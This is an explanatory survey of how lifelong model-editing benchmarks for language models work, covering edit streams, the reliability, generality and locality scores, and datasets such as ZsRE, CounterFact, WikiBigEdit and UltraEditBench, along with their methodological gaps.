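# How lifelong model-editing benchmarks measure success and what they omit

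## What a lifelong editing test consists of

Model editing changes individual facts in a trained language model without retraining it. An editing method, or editor, alters or adds to the model's weights, the numerical parameters that hold what it has learned. The edited model should give a new answer to one question and, ideally, the same answers as before to every other. Lifelong editing makes such changes one after another to the same model, often a thousand or more. The largest run reported in *UltraEdit* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) made two million. To test an editor in this setting, researchers assemble a list of changes, apply them, question the edited model and score its answers.

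### Facts, edits and the case for editing

Papers on editing commonly treat a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) use the example of the Space Needle, where the tower is the subject, its location is the relation and Seattle is the object. An edit keeps the subject and relation but changes the object, in this case to Paris.

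In practice, the editor receives an edit prompt, which is a question or an unfinished sentence, and a target, which is the answer the model should now give. Many prompts can express the same triple, since a user can ask where the Space Needle is or which city to visit to see it. The editor normally works from a single wording, so a test has to check whether the change also applies to the others.

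Besides replacing an old answer, an edit can insert a fact that the model never had or erase one, such as a piece of private data (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024, *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*). Erasure fits the prompt-and-target format less well, because there is no new answer to look for.

The usual argument for editing is that it costs less than retraining. Facts go out of date, and models get some wrong from the start. Retraining could fix both problems, but Gu and colleagues consider it far too expensive and slow for frequent updates. Fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on a small dataset, costs less. According to *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025), people fine-tune a model to adapt it to a task, and edit it to update its facts with little data and computing. The two overlap, since some editing methods are themselves forms of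 fine-tuning.

An alternative to editing is to put the new fact into the prompt, usually by retrieving a document. Gu and colleagues object that retrieved text can conflict with what the model has stored. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) study only editors that work through parameters in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, but they acknowledge that supplying facts in the prompt may work better for question answering. Scores that only compare editors with one another don't show whether editing works better than retrieval.

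### How a model produces an answer

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. To write an answer, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer *y* to a prompt *x* is therefore a product, with each token conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it:

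P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Under greedy decoding, the model picks the most probable token at every step. This removes random sampling, so if an answer changes after an edit, the edit is the likely cause. Yang and colleagues use greedy decoding, and so do Jung, Son and Lim (2026) in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, who say they chose it in part to control randomness. One wrong token can still lead to more errors later in the answer, because the model predicts each new token from the ones it has already written.

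### One edit, a batch, a stream

For years, the default test evaluated edits one at a time. *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure in which the tester changes one fact, tests the model, and undoes the change before moving to the next fact. Even in a run over ten thousand facts, the model never contains more than one edit at once.

A batch edit puts several changes into a single update, and the batch size is the number of changes in it. An edit stream is different, because nobody resets the model between updates. Each update starts from the model that the last one left behind:

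model t = edit(model t−1, edit t), for t = 1, 2, …, N

Model 0 is the original model, and model N is the model after every edit in the stream has been applied. If the edits come in batches, batch t takes the place of edit t.

The names for these set-ups vary. Wang and Li (2024), in *LEMoE*, call a stream of batches "lifelong editing" and reserve "sequential editing" for a stream with batch size 1, while *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) uses the two names interchangeably. The total number of edits and the batch size are a better guide than the name. For example, Gu and colleagues apply 100 edits per update with every editor except WISE, which takes one at a time. A stream of 20,000 edits therefore means 20,000 successive updates for WISE and 200 for the other editors.

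Results change quickly as edits accumulate. Yao and colleagues took editors that did well on single edits and ran them without resetting the model between edits. ROME held up through 10 edits but had degraded by 100. MEND had already lost much of its accuracy at 10. MEMIT declined past 100, though less steeply than ROME, and editors that left the original weights frozen generally stayed stable. Yao and colleagues attribute the declines to the model drifting further from its original state with every update. Yang and colleagues add a more specific cause for MEND, which relies on a helper network trained on the original model. The weight changes this network predicts no longer suit a model that earlier edits have altered.

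### The editors under test

The same dozen or so editors turn up in paper after paper, and they fall into a few families.

FT-M fine-tunes the model with a loss computed only on the target answer, not the prompt. LoRA, another fine-tuning method, freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices instead.

**Locate-then-edit** methods first find the part of the network that recalls a fact, then rewrite the weights there. ROME changes one layer for one fact at a time. MEMIT spreads the change over several layers and can write many facts at once. AlphaEdit restricts the change to directions that it calculates should leave preserved facts undisturbed.

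**Learned update networks.** MEND trains a small second network to turn a fine-tuning update into a more contained weight change. RLEdit trains such a network with reinforcement learning, using a reward summed over a whole sequence of edits.

GRACE and WISE both store edits in added memory. GRACE leaves the model's weights unchanged and keeps a codebook of corrections, which it substitutes inside the network when a prompt resembles a stored edit. WISE writes edits into a copy of part of one layer, and a router sends each query to either the original or the copy.

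UltraEdit, an editing method by Gu and colleagues, calculates each weight change with a closed-form formula, without training a helper network or storing past edits. It keeps running averages of the formula's inputs so that their scale stays steady as the model changes.

An editor's family limits which tests it can take. Zhang and colleagues list MEND, MEMIT and AlphaEdit as able to make edits in batches, and ROME and GRACE as limited to one edit at a time. Locate-then-edit methods generally need to know which words of the prompt name the subject, so they can't be tested on a dataset that doesn't mark them. Some comparisons exclude a family on principle. For example, *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* leaves out memory editors because they store facts outside the model's own parameters.

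### One record and three scores

Yang and colleagues built a dataset called QAEdit from 19,249 questions in three existing question-answering collections. Its targets are true answers, and each model in their single-edit tests faced only the questions that it had got wrong before editing (12,715 of them for the model Llama-2-7b-chat). An edit in this dataset is thus a correction. One record concerns the photographer Grete Stern:

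| Field | Content | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Edit prompt | To whom was Grete Stern married? | reliability |
| Target | Horacio Coppola | reliability, generality |
| Subject | Grete Stern | input for editors that need it |
| Reworded prompt | Who was the spouse of Grete Stern? | generality |
| Unrelated question | When was the clock tower built in London? | locality |
| Recorded answer to the unrelated question | 1859 | locality, under some definitions |

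The original collections supplied only the first two fields. Yang and colleagues used GPT-4 to pick out the subject and write the rewording, and they drew the unrelated question at random from ZsRE, an older editing dataset.

Benchmarks compute three scores from such a record. The standard form of these scores comes from Yao and colleagues, and later papers use it with small changes. In the formulas below, M₀ is the original model and M the edited one. Edit t has edit prompt pₜ, target aₜ, reworded prompt rₜ and unrelated question uₜ. The function "match" returns 1 if two answers count as the same, 0 if they do not, and a value in between where the scoring allows partial credit. Each sum runs over all N edits.

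*Reliability* is how often the edited model gives the new answer to the edit prompt itself. Many papers call it efficacy.

reliability = (1/N) Σ match(M(pₜ), aₜ)

For the record above, the tester asks to whom Grete Stern was married and looks for Horacio Coppola.

*Generality*, or generalization, is how often the new answer also appears when the question comes in other words.

generality = (1/N) Σ match(M(rₜ), aₜ)

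The target stays the same and only the question changes, to the one about Grete Stern's spouse.

*Locality*, or specificity, is how far the answers to unrelated questions stay as they were.

locality = (1/N) Σ match(M(uₜ), M₀(uₜ))

Here the tester compares the edited model's answer with the original model's. If both models date the clock tower to 1843, the edit passes, even though the recorded answer is 1859. Other papers compare the edited model's answer with the recorded answer instead.

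None of the three measures means much alone. An editor that does nothing has perfect locality, and a model that answers "Horacio Coppola" to every question passes the reliability and generality tests on this record. Yao and colleagues got a result close to the second case when they fine-tuned selected layers of GPT-J on CounterFact, a dataset of deliberately false facts. Reliability was 99.9% and generality 97.5%, but locality was only 1.0%. The model was reset after each edit, so a single edit was enough to change nearly every unrelated answer in the test.

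### What the formulas leave open

Two laboratories can use these formulas on the same edits and get very different numbers, because the formulas do not specify how M produces its answer or what counts as a match. M may generate text freely until it stops, or the tester may feed it the correct preceding tokens at each step, which is called teacher forcing. If the target is "Horacio Coppola", the tester must also decide how to score "Horacio", which is half of the target, and "Horacio Coppola Horacio Coppola", which contains the whole target but is still a defective answer. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) defines its scores with an all-or-nothing function, whereas other papers give credit token by token. Yang and colleagues distinguish four choices in testing: the text around the question, how the model generates its answer, where the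 tester cuts off the output, and how the output is compared with the target.

A test on a stream of edits must also specify whether M is the model right after edit t or the model after all N edits. *HoReN* (2026), which presents an editor based on memory retrieval, requires the final model to satisfy the conditions for every edit in the stream. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) states its conditions for the current batch and requires unrelated answers to stay close to those of the model just before that batch. Under the second definition, a model could pass after every batch even if its unrelated answers end up far from those of the original model.

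Wang and Li measured how much the timing of the test affects the score. They made 1,000 edits to Llama-2-7B in 100 batches of 10, using an adaptor that adds several small networks to the model and routes each input to one of them. Reliability on each batch was almost always 100% when they tested it immediately after editing, but reliability over all the edits was only about 60% when they tested once at the end, and some of the earliest edits scored close to zero. The gap reflects retention, meaning how well earlier edits survive later ones, which cannot be detected by testing each batch only immediately after editing. Gu and colleagues therefore score edits after the last update, as do Jung and colleagues in their main experiments.

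## Turning ZsRE and CounterFact into a stream of edits

Lifelong editing papers commonly take their edits from two datasets, ZsRE and CounterFact. Researchers built ZsRE for a different task and CounterFact for testing one edit at a time. To turn both into streams of edits, later researchers had to choose how many edits to make, how many to put in each update, what order to make them in, and which model to edit. Some of these choices can change which editor scores best.

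### ZsRE

ZsRE is short for zero-shot relation extraction, which means pulling facts out of text without training on facts of that kind. In *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension*, Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017) recast this task as question answering. For example, given a sentence about Steve Jobs and a question about what he did for a living, a reading system had to find the answer in the sentence. To keep costs down, the team paid crowd workers to write question templates for whole relations ("Who is x married to?") instead of questions about single facts. This cost about $1,250 and yielded 1,192 usable templates for 120 relations. Filling the templates with names from an existing dataset produced more than 30 million examples.

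Editing papers keep the question and answer but drop the sentence, because the model has to answer from memory. According to Meng and colleagues, *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (De Cao, Aziz and Titov, 2021) was the first paper to evaluate factual knowledge with ZsRE. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021), the MEND paper, then extended the dataset by adding a randomly sampled, unrelated question to each record. The rewordings come from back-translation, which means translating a question into another language and back.

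Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Serial Lifelong Editing via Mixture of Knowledge Experts*, print this record:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Edit prompt | Which continent is Berkner Island in? |
| Target | South America |
| Reworded prompt | On which continent is Berkner Island located? |
| Unrelated question | who gets the golden boot if its a tie? |
| Recorded answer to the unrelated question | shared |

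Berkner Island is in Antarctica, so this edit would make the model wrong. Meng and colleagues describe ZsRE's records as factual statements, while Yang and colleagues describe them as counterfactual. The target field of any copy is worth checking before use, since a model may already give a true answer but is much less likely to give a false one.

Cheng and colleagues count 163,196 training examples and 19,086 test examples. Other papers use less of the data. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) use about 20,000 records for training and 20,000 for testing in *HiEdit*, which presents an editor that picks different layers to change for each edit. Meng and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both test on 10,000.

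Only editors with a learned update network need the training records, and their scores depend heavily on which data they are trained on. When Meng and colleagues tested MEND on GPT-2 XL, it reached 75.9% reliability on ZsRE with its standard network, which was trained on Wikipedia text, and 99.4% with a network trained on ZsRE itself.

### CounterFact

Meng and colleagues released CounterFact together with the editor ROME. It has 21,919 records, and each starts from a true fact in ParaRel, an existing collection of facts with hand-written sentence templates. They replaced the true object with another one that ParaRel lists for the same relation. The new statement is therefore of the right type (a city stays a city) but false. One of their examples changes Pierre Curie's area of work from physics to medicine:

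| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Edit prompt | Pierre Curie's area of work is |
| True answer | physics |
| Target | medicine |
| Two reworded prompts | other templates for the same relation, with his name filled in |
| Ten neighbour prompts | sentences about other people who share the true answer, such as the physicist Robert A. Millikan |
| Generation prompts | openings for free text, such as "Pierre Curie often collaborated with" |
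| Reference texts | Wikipedia articles about people who really do work in medicine |

CounterFact's targets are deliberately false. Earlier benchmarks often used targets that the model already rated as likely, which made editing look easier than it was. A false answer usually starts with a low probability, so if it is more probable than the true answer after the edit, the edit is probably responsible. Before any editing, GPT-2 XL gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one on 22.2% of the edit prompts. Wang and colleagues report only 7.2% for the newer Llama-3-8B, which suggests that such targets don't get easier as models improve. The drawback is that every successful edit makes the model less accurate, because it replaces a true answer with a false one.

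CounterFact has no standard test set either. Meng and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL on 7,500 records and GPT-J on 2,000. Wang and colleagues split the dataset into halves of about 10,000 records each, one for training and one for testing.

### From records to a stream

The records in both datasets are independent and have no natural order. ROME's original tests edited one fact at a time. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* applied up to 125 ZsRE edits at once by computing a weight change for each edit and adding the changes together. At 125 edits, 67% succeeded. Because all the edits were made in a single batch, the test couldn't measure how later edits affect earlier ones.

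To make a stream, a tester samples N records, puts them in some order and gives the editor each prompt and target in turn. The tester withholds the other fields from the editor and uses them later to test the model.

Cheng and colleagues credit this set-up to Transformer-Patcher, an editor that adds a few neurons to the network for new edits. Yang and colleagues cite the same work, along with GRACE, as the precedent for giving the editor one record per update. *HoReN* takes its task definition from WISE, which gives each step of the stream its own rewording and unrelated question.

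MEMIT instead writes thousands of facts in a single update. Later papers turn this into a stream by applying MEMIT to one batch after another. AlphaEdit is designed for this kind of repeated editing.

### How many edits, and how many at once

The length of the stream can change which editor ranks higher. *HoReN* compares editors on ZsRE streams of 100 to 50,000 edits, using the geometric mean of reliability, generality and locality. After 1,000 edits to LLaMA-3.1-8B, AlphaEdit scored 0.87 and WISE 0.71. By 10,000 edits AlphaEdit had fallen to 0.08, whereas WISE declined slowly and got no lower than 0.51.

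The datasets also limit how long a stream can be. CounterFact has 21,919 records and the ZsRE test split has 19,086, so a run of 50,000 different edits has to use ZsRE's training examples as well.

Batch size determines how many times the editor changes the model. Wang and colleagues made 8,000 edits one at a time, which they write as 8000\*1, and contrast this with the 400\*20 and 80\*100 set-ups of earlier work. The table adds the 20,000-edit run by Gu and colleagues, as it applies to most of their editors:

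| Set-up | Total edits | Edits per update | Updates to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8000\*1 | 8,000 | 1 | 8,000 |
| 400\*20 | 8,000 | 20 | 400 |
| 80\*100 | 8,000 | 100 | 80 |
| 20,000 edits, 100 at a time | 20,000 | 100 | 200 |

The 20,000-edit run, the largest of the four, changes the model only a fortieth as often as 8000\*1, but each update has to add 100 facts at once. Judging how demanding a test is therefore requires looking at both the number of updates and the number of facts in each.

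In the 8000\*1 set-up on ZsRE with Llama-3-8B, Wang and colleagues found reliability of 0.0% for MEMIT, 16.2% for AlphaEdit, 81.4% for RLEdit and 82.1% for their own editor. They attribute the zeros partly to the use of editors that were designed for isolated changes and cannot cope with thousands of updates in a row. This is plausible, but their main comparison uses the same batch size throughout, so it can't separate the effect of many updates from the effect of many facts.

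Yang and colleagues varied the batch size on Llama-3-8B, with questions from QAEdit, and found opposite trends for two editors. MEMIT did best with all the edits in one batch, and its scores fell sharply as the batches got smaller. FT-M did best with one edit at a time and got worse as the batches grew. They suggest this is because FT-M minimizes a single loss for the whole batch, which can sacrifice individual edits, while MEMIT works out a change for each fact separately before combining them. With 1,000 edits, neither editor scored as high as 30% at any batch size tested.

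This makes it hard to compare editors fairly. A shared batch size of 1 favours FT-M, and a large shared batch favours MEMIT. Letting each editor use its best setting doesn't help, because MEMIT would then make one large update and wouldn't be tested on a stream. The most useful batch size is probably the one that matches the intended use. If corrections arrive one by one and have to take effect immediately, a good score on batches of 100 is of little help.

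### Order, base model and facts already known

Most papers test only one random order of edits, but Wang and Li found that order can matter a lot. They shuffled the same ZsRE edits 100 times and applied each ordering in ten batches, using the same model and adaptor as in their retention test. With 1,000 edits, reliability varied by more than 20 points between orders, and with 100 edits it varied even more. Scores tended to be higher when the edits within a batch were similar in meaning and the batches differed from one another.

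Wang and Li's editor, LEMoE, uses this order effect by clustering the edits before it starts. That is possible when the whole dataset is available, but in deployment nobody knows what future corrections will be. Wang and Li measured order effects on only one type of editor, so order may matter less for others. Running an editor on a few shuffles of the edits and reporting the range of scores would show how much order matters for it.

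Results also depend on the base model, sometimes more than on the editor. In *HoReN*'s tests with 1,000 ZsRE edits, GRACE's reliability was at least 0.99 on three models but 0.43 on the fourth, the 32-billion-parameter SEA-LION. UltraEdit's locality was 0.54 on LLaMA-3.1-8B and 0.89 on Qwen-2.5-7B.

Researchers also choose whether to remove facts that the model already gets right. Wang and colleagues report that, before any editing, Llama-3-8B scored 36.6% on their ZsRE edit prompts and Gemma-2-9B scored 32.8%. These scores include both correct answers and partial credit for individual tokens. After 8,000 edits by plain fine-tuning, Gemma scored 35.4%, only 2.6 points higher than before editing. Llama edited with AlphaEdit scored 16.2%, less than half its score before editing.

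Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by filtering QAEdit for questions that the model got wrong, but in their single-edit tests this gave each model a different set of edits. For streams of 1,000 edits, they chose questions that all three of their models had missed, so the models can be compared. They didn't filter ZsRE or CounterFact this way. A tester who keeps the standard records needs to report the unedited model's score next to the results.

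### Scoring at once or at the end

Testing right after each update and testing at the end of the stream give two versions of reliability. With Mₜ as the model just after the update that contains edit t, and M_N as the final model, they are:

immediate reliability = (1/N) Σ match(Mₜ(pₜ), aₜ)

final reliability = (1/N) Σ match(M_N(pₜ), aₜ)

A small invented example shows how a gap like the one Wang and Li measured between the two can arise. Suppose an editor applies 100 edits in five batches of 20. Every edit succeeds at first, but later updates overwrite most of the earlier ones:

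| Batch | Correct right after its own update | Correct after all five updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| 2 | 20 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| 3 | 20 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| 4 | 20 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| 5 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Total | 100% | 40% |

Immediate reliability is 100% and final reliability is 40%. The final score overstates retention because it includes the last batch, which no later update could have overwritten. Of the 80 edits that were followed by another update, 20 remain, or 25%. The final score also depends on the length of the stream. If this editor can never hold more than about 40 edits, its final reliability after 1,000 edits will be about 4%, while its immediate reliability may still be 100%.

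Real editors can lose earlier edits while also getting worse at making new ones. Yang and colleagues split 100 QAEdit questions into five batches of 20, applied them to Llama-3-8B with MEMIT, and retested every earlier batch after each update. The first batch scored well initially, then dropped sharply as more edits were applied. Later batches scored lower even when first applied. A final score alone doesn't show whether a failed edit was lost or never worked.

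Retesting every batch so far after each update is the most informative approach, but it takes 15 batch tests for five batches and 5,050 for 100. Wang and colleagues use a measure that requires less testing, called Edited Retention. It averages the reliability and generality scores for only the edits at the start of the stream, which are the first 500 on ZsRE.

| Editor (ZsRE, Llama-3-8B, 8000\*1) | Average of reliability and generality, all edits | Edited Retention |
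|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 38.3% |
| AlphaEdit | 15.4% | 9.1% |
| RLEdit | 80.5% | 70.7% |
| HiEdit | 81.0% | 75.2% |

RLEdit and HiEdit score almost the same over the whole stream, but HiEdit scores higher on the oldest 500 edits. In longer runs, the existing editors' scores on those edits fell markedly after about 5,000 edits.

Edited Retention has two weaknesses. An unedited model scores 38.3% rather than zero, and the metric counts an early edit that never worked as one the model forgot. Also testing each of the same 500 edits right after it is made would fix the second problem, because the tester could then calculate what share of the initial successes survived.

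### When the same fact changes again

Streams from ZsRE and CounterFact rarely change the same fact twice. Standard streams use each question once, and even subjects seldom recur in CounterFact (its 21,919 records cover 20,391 subjects). Many real facts change repeatedly, such as Cheng and colleagues' example of the reigning NBA champion, which can change every season. An editor for such facts has to replace its own earlier edits as well as the model's original answer.

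They built a benchmark to test this. For each question from ZsRE and Wiki CF, another dataset of false facts, GPT-4o generated ten plausible alternative answers. After manually removing repeated and defective ones, they kept eight per question. The ZsRE part has 11,301 questions and 90,408 edits, and the Wiki CF part has 2,340 questions and 18,720 edits. In the main test, the editor makes 1,000 edits to Llama-2-7B, one at a time, giving each of 125 questions eight successive answers. Only the latest answer to each question counts as correct.

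The table compares reliability on this test with reliability on an ordinary ZsRE stream of the same length:

| Editor | 1,000 questions, one answer each | 125 questions, eight answers each |
|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 98% | 1% |
| WISE, choosing among its memories | 81% | 67% |
| WISE, with its memories merged | 77% | 68% |
| Cheng and colleagues' editor | 83% | 85% |
| MEMIT | 4% | 2% |

GRACE goes from the best score to the worst, even though the model has to retain only 125 current answers instead of 1,000. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to its codebook. Each stored correction covers a region around its prompt, and when a new answer conflicts with an old one, GRACE shrinks the old region and adds another entry. After several changes, the codebook has multiple entries for the same question. WISE has a milder problem: it can store successive answers in different memories and then use an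 outdated one. Their proposed editor sends edits on the same topic to the same memory, so new answers overwrite old ones.

*HoReN*, which builds on GRACE's codebook, also keeps a stored entry when a new answer conflicts with it and adds a separate entry for the new answer. Its strong results on 50,000 ZsRE edits provide little evidence of how well this works, because a stream of distinct questions seldom creates such a conflict.

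GPT-4o invented the benchmark's eight answers, which don't follow any real history. A wrong reply also isn't necessarily an outdated one. Cheng and colleagues report that their own editor garbled "Gae Aulenti" into "illes Aulenti". To find out whether a model has fallen back on an old answer, testers have to compare its reply with all the previous targets for that question. Retention tests also have to track which answers newer edits have replaced, because a model that still gives a replaced answer is wrong.

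## The larger benchmarks WikiBigEdit and UltraEditBench

WikiBigEdit and UltraEditBench are newer and much larger than ZsRE and CounterFact, which each have about 20,000 test records and don't include changes to real facts over time. WikiBigEdit has about half a million questions on facts that people added or changed in Wikidata, a free online knowledge base, between February and July 2024. UltraEditBench has about two million questions on facts from a fixed extract of Wikidata. A language model wrote the questions in both benchmarks from subject-relation-object triples, so nobody has read most of the records.

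### From Wikidata snapshots to test questions

Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) introduced WikiBigEdit in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*. They wanted real changes, in roughly the volume that a deployed model would need between one release and the next. Their software compares two dated snapshots of Wikidata and turns the differences into edits and test questions. It works in seven automatic steps:

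1. Download the latest snapshot and compare it with the previous one. This gives a set of unchanged triples and a set of triples that are new or updated.
2. Remove triples that are circular or that contain non-Roman characters, single characters or overly long phrases. Also remove any subject and relation with several objects, because the question would have more than one right answer.
3. Pair each changed triple with another that has a similar subject and relation but a different object. The model's answer about this second triple should stay the same.
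4. Look for changed triples that connect. For example, podcasts are named after the iPod, and Apple manufactures the iPod. About 3.9% of the changed triples can be combined in this way.
5. Have GPT-3.5 turn each triple into a question, with the exact text of the object as the answer. The triple (Turnberry Lighthouse, color, white) becomes "What is the color of Turnberry Lighthouse?" GPT-4o-mini writes the questions for connected triples and leaves out the linking entity, here the iPod.
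6. Have GPT-4o-mini reword each edit question twice, once plainly and once in the voice of a detective, a casual friend, a pirate, a philosopher or a caveman.
7. Check that each question contains its subject and relation without giving away the answer, and that the answer contains the right object.

The output supports five tests. The update test uses the original edit question to measure reliability. The rephrase test measures generality, as does the persona test, which uses the more colourful rewordings. The multi-hop test checks whether the model can combine two edited facts. The locality test uses the similar but separate facts from step 3.

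The first release covers eight intervals, which Thede and colleagues call time steps:

| Time step | Interval (2024) | Question-answer pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 20 February | 26,790 |
| 2 | 20 February to 1 March | 32,901 |
| 3 | 1 to 20 March | 54,802 |
| 4 | 20 March to 1 April | 43,554 |
| 5 | 1 April to 1 May | 121,754 |
| 6 | 1 May to 1 June | 101,550 |
| 7 | 1 to 20 June | 69,251 |
| 8 | 20 June to 1 July | 55,433 |
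| Total | | 506,035 |

The dates show when Wikidata changed, which is not always when the fact itself changed. One question asks who Omar Khayyám's doctoral advisor was. Khayyám died in the twelfth century, so this edit must have filled a gap or corrected an entry. Only 10,409 of the pairs, about 2%, come with a date for the fact itself. Many of those dates are recent, but a good number fall long before 2024. The published counts also don't separate facts that replaced an older value from facts that were missing before. This difference matters for editing because replacing a value means overriding an answer the model may have learned, whereas a missing fact may have no competing answer.

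Thede and colleagues tested five unedited models and found that accuracy on the benchmark was fairly steady for facts dated between 1800 and 2022, then dropped for 2023 and 2024. Accuracy was also lower for names that seldom appear in a large training corpus. An editor therefore has more errors to correct on some parts of the benchmark than on others, and an average over all the questions doesn't show this.

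### How WikiBigEdit computes accuracy

Thede and colleagues define an edit as successful when the model's answer equals the target, and they report mean accuracy. They don't give a formula for comparing an answer with its target or say whether a partly correct answer earns credit.

According to the project's code page, *WikiBigEdit*, the experiments run on an adapted version of EasyEdit, a widely used software package for model editing. A March 2025 entry in EasyEdit's documentation describes token-level teacher forcing as the package's "original" form of evaluation. WikiBigEdit's accuracy is therefore probably token match under teacher forcing, meaning the share of target tokens that the model predicts correctly.

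The published numbers are consistent with this reading but don't confirm it. Before any editing, the five models score between 41% and 50% on the update questions, yet Thede and colleagues label 82% of the pairs "unsolved". If each answer received either full marks or nothing, a score of 45% would leave 55% unsolved. Partial credit could explain the difference, because a model can earn points for many answers that aren't entirely right. The difference could also arise if "unsolved" means that at least one of the five models failed.

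The appendix formally defines locality as the edited model giving the same answers as the original one, so any unedited model should score 100%. The unedited models score 40% to 49%, so the reported figure must measure agreement with the recorded answers.

### Editors against retrieval and LoRA

Besides specialised editors, Thede and colleagues tested two general update methods on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral, Gemma and xGen.

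Their retrieval system leaves the model unchanged. It stores every edit question with its answer and an embedding, which is a numerical representation of the question's meaning. For each new question, the system finds the two stored questions with the most similar embeddings and places them and their answers before the new question.

The other approach is continual fine-tuning with LoRA. For each time step, the researchers trained LoRA's added matrices on all of that step's edits, going through the data ten times. One version carried the same matrices from step to step. The other, LoRA with merging, blended the trained weights back into the model after each step:

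merged weights = 0.75 × weights before the step + 0.25 × weights after training

Keeping most of the old weights makes each step's changes smaller. Compared with equal weighting, the 0.75 setting learned less at first but was more stable over the eight steps.

The table gives accuracy on the update questions, measured after each time step on that step's own edits and averaged over the eight steps:

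| Model | Unedited | Retrieval | LoRA | LoRA with merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 49.9% | 96.2% | 63.1% | 67.4% |
| Llama-3-8b | 46.9% | 99.2% | 62.8% | 64.8% |
| Mistral-7b | 48.8% | 99.3% | 29.2% | 61.8% |
| Gemma-7b | 40.6% | 95.1% | 57.4% | 60.1% |
| xGen-7b | 40.8% | 96.0% | 51.5% | 62.4% |

Retrieval performed best by a wide margin. The update test favours it because the test question is identical to the stored one, but retrieval also scored 82% to 86% on the plain rewordings. It helped much less with multi-hop questions. Plain LoRA did well for about the first 100,000 edits and then declined, eventually to the level of the unedited model or below. LoRA with merging started more slowly, overtook plain LoRA at around 100,000 edits and lost few of its earlier edits.

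The specialised editors didn't get that far. On Llama-2-7b, accuracy with ROME, MEMIT and R-ROME, a variant of ROME, fell to almost zero within about 250 edits. WISE never wrecked the model, but it kept up with retrieval for fewer than 500 edits and then declined steadily. By 10,000 edits, the model answered the update questions no better than the unedited model. WISE followed the same course on Llama-3 and Mistral during the first time step.

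MEMIT's early collapse contrasts with the original MEMIT experiments, which wrote 10,000 facts successfully. Thede and colleagues traced the difference to batch size. When they applied the first 10,000 WikiBigEdit edits in one update, the model stayed stable, although its accuracy on those edits was still lower than before editing. With batches of 1,000 or 5,000, the first batch went well but the model collapsed in the following ones. Yang and colleagues also found, using other data, that one large batch worked better than several smaller ones.

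Batch size also complicates the comparison between editors and LoRA. LoRA trained on a whole time step at once, up to 121,754 pairs, and made ten passes over it, while the editors in the main test received a long run of small updates. LoRA's advantage may therefore come partly from the update schedule.

Retrieval, unlike the other methods, makes every answer slower. Searching the store and reading a longer prompt roughly doubled the time the model needed per question, whereas LoRA added almost none. Thede and colleagues therefore recommend retrieval where the extra time is acceptable and LoRA with merging where it isn't. Their case against specialised editors is based on four methods, all older than AlphaEdit, RLEdit and UltraEdit, which keep working through considerably more edits.

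### How UltraEditBench reached two million records

Gu and colleagues built UltraEditBench to test their own editor, UltraEdit, at a scale that no existing dataset allowed. They took triples from Wikidata5M, a published extract of Wikidata, and used each object as the correct answer. GPT-4o-mini wrote the questions from the subject and relation, under limits on length and phrasing meant to keep the wording varied.

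The dataset has 2,008,326 records. Each contains an edit question, a rewording with the same answer and an unrelated question, so it supports only the three standard scores. The edit question always includes the subject's name, which editors such as ROME and MEMIT need. No question may contain its own answer.

The material is fairly uniform. People account for 45% of the records and organisations for another 13%. About 88% of the answers are one to three words long, and the questions average 11 tokens. The subjects' names come from many languages, and only 32% are English. Gu and colleagues also take it as a sign of variety that 56% of the distinct words occur just once. In a dataset full of personal and place names, this is weak evidence that the questions are varied.

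For quality control they spot-checked a random subset for accuracy, fluency and agreement between question and answer. They report neither the size of this subset nor how many errors they found. The case studies printed in the paper give some idea of what slipped through. These four come from a set of seven, with Llama-3-8B as the model:

| Question | Recorded answer | Before editing | After editing |
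|---|---|---|---|
| What is the country of citizenship for Olivier Renard? | belgie | Oliviergium | belgie |
| What is the profession of shamsulanuar nasarah? | Politician | Shician | Politician |
| What is the place of birth of jyotsna radhakrishnan? | kuwet | Jwaitali | malwet |
| Which location shares a border with guipronvel? | plouguin | Guzguer | Saintouguin |

"Belgie" is the Dutch name for Belgium without its accent, and "kuwet" is a non-standard spelling of Kuwait. They may come from the alternative names that Wikidata stores for each entity. A model that answered "Belgium" or "Kuwait" would be right, but a strict comparison with the recorded answer would mark it wrong. A successful edit teaches the model to answer an English question with "belgie". Plouguin is probably one of several correct answers to the question about Guipronvel, because a place usually borders several others.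 Step 2 of the WikiBigEdit pipeline removes questions of this kind.

The strange outputs in the "before" column look like the result of teacher forcing, with the model's choice at each position joined into one string. In the first row, the model would have begun with "Olivier", then continued with "gium" after the tester supplied the correct opening, "bel". Likewise, "Jwaitali" makes sense if the model produced "wait" after being given "ku". If so, the unedited model was completing the usual English spellings and losing credit for it.

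Seven hand-picked examples can't give an error rate for two million records. A tester could estimate one by reading a few hundred records chosen at random, which would be worth doing before treating a one- or two-point difference between editors as real.

### UltraEdit's results at full size

Gu and colleagues ran UltraEdit on 20,000 edits and on the full two million, with these results:

| Model | Reliability, unedited | Reliability, 20,000 edits | Reliability, 2 million edits | Generality, 20,000 edits | Generality, 2 million edits |
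|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 22.0% | 84.0% | 81.7% | 76.6% | 76.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 30.8% | 83.7% | 81.7% | 77.3% | 77.3% |
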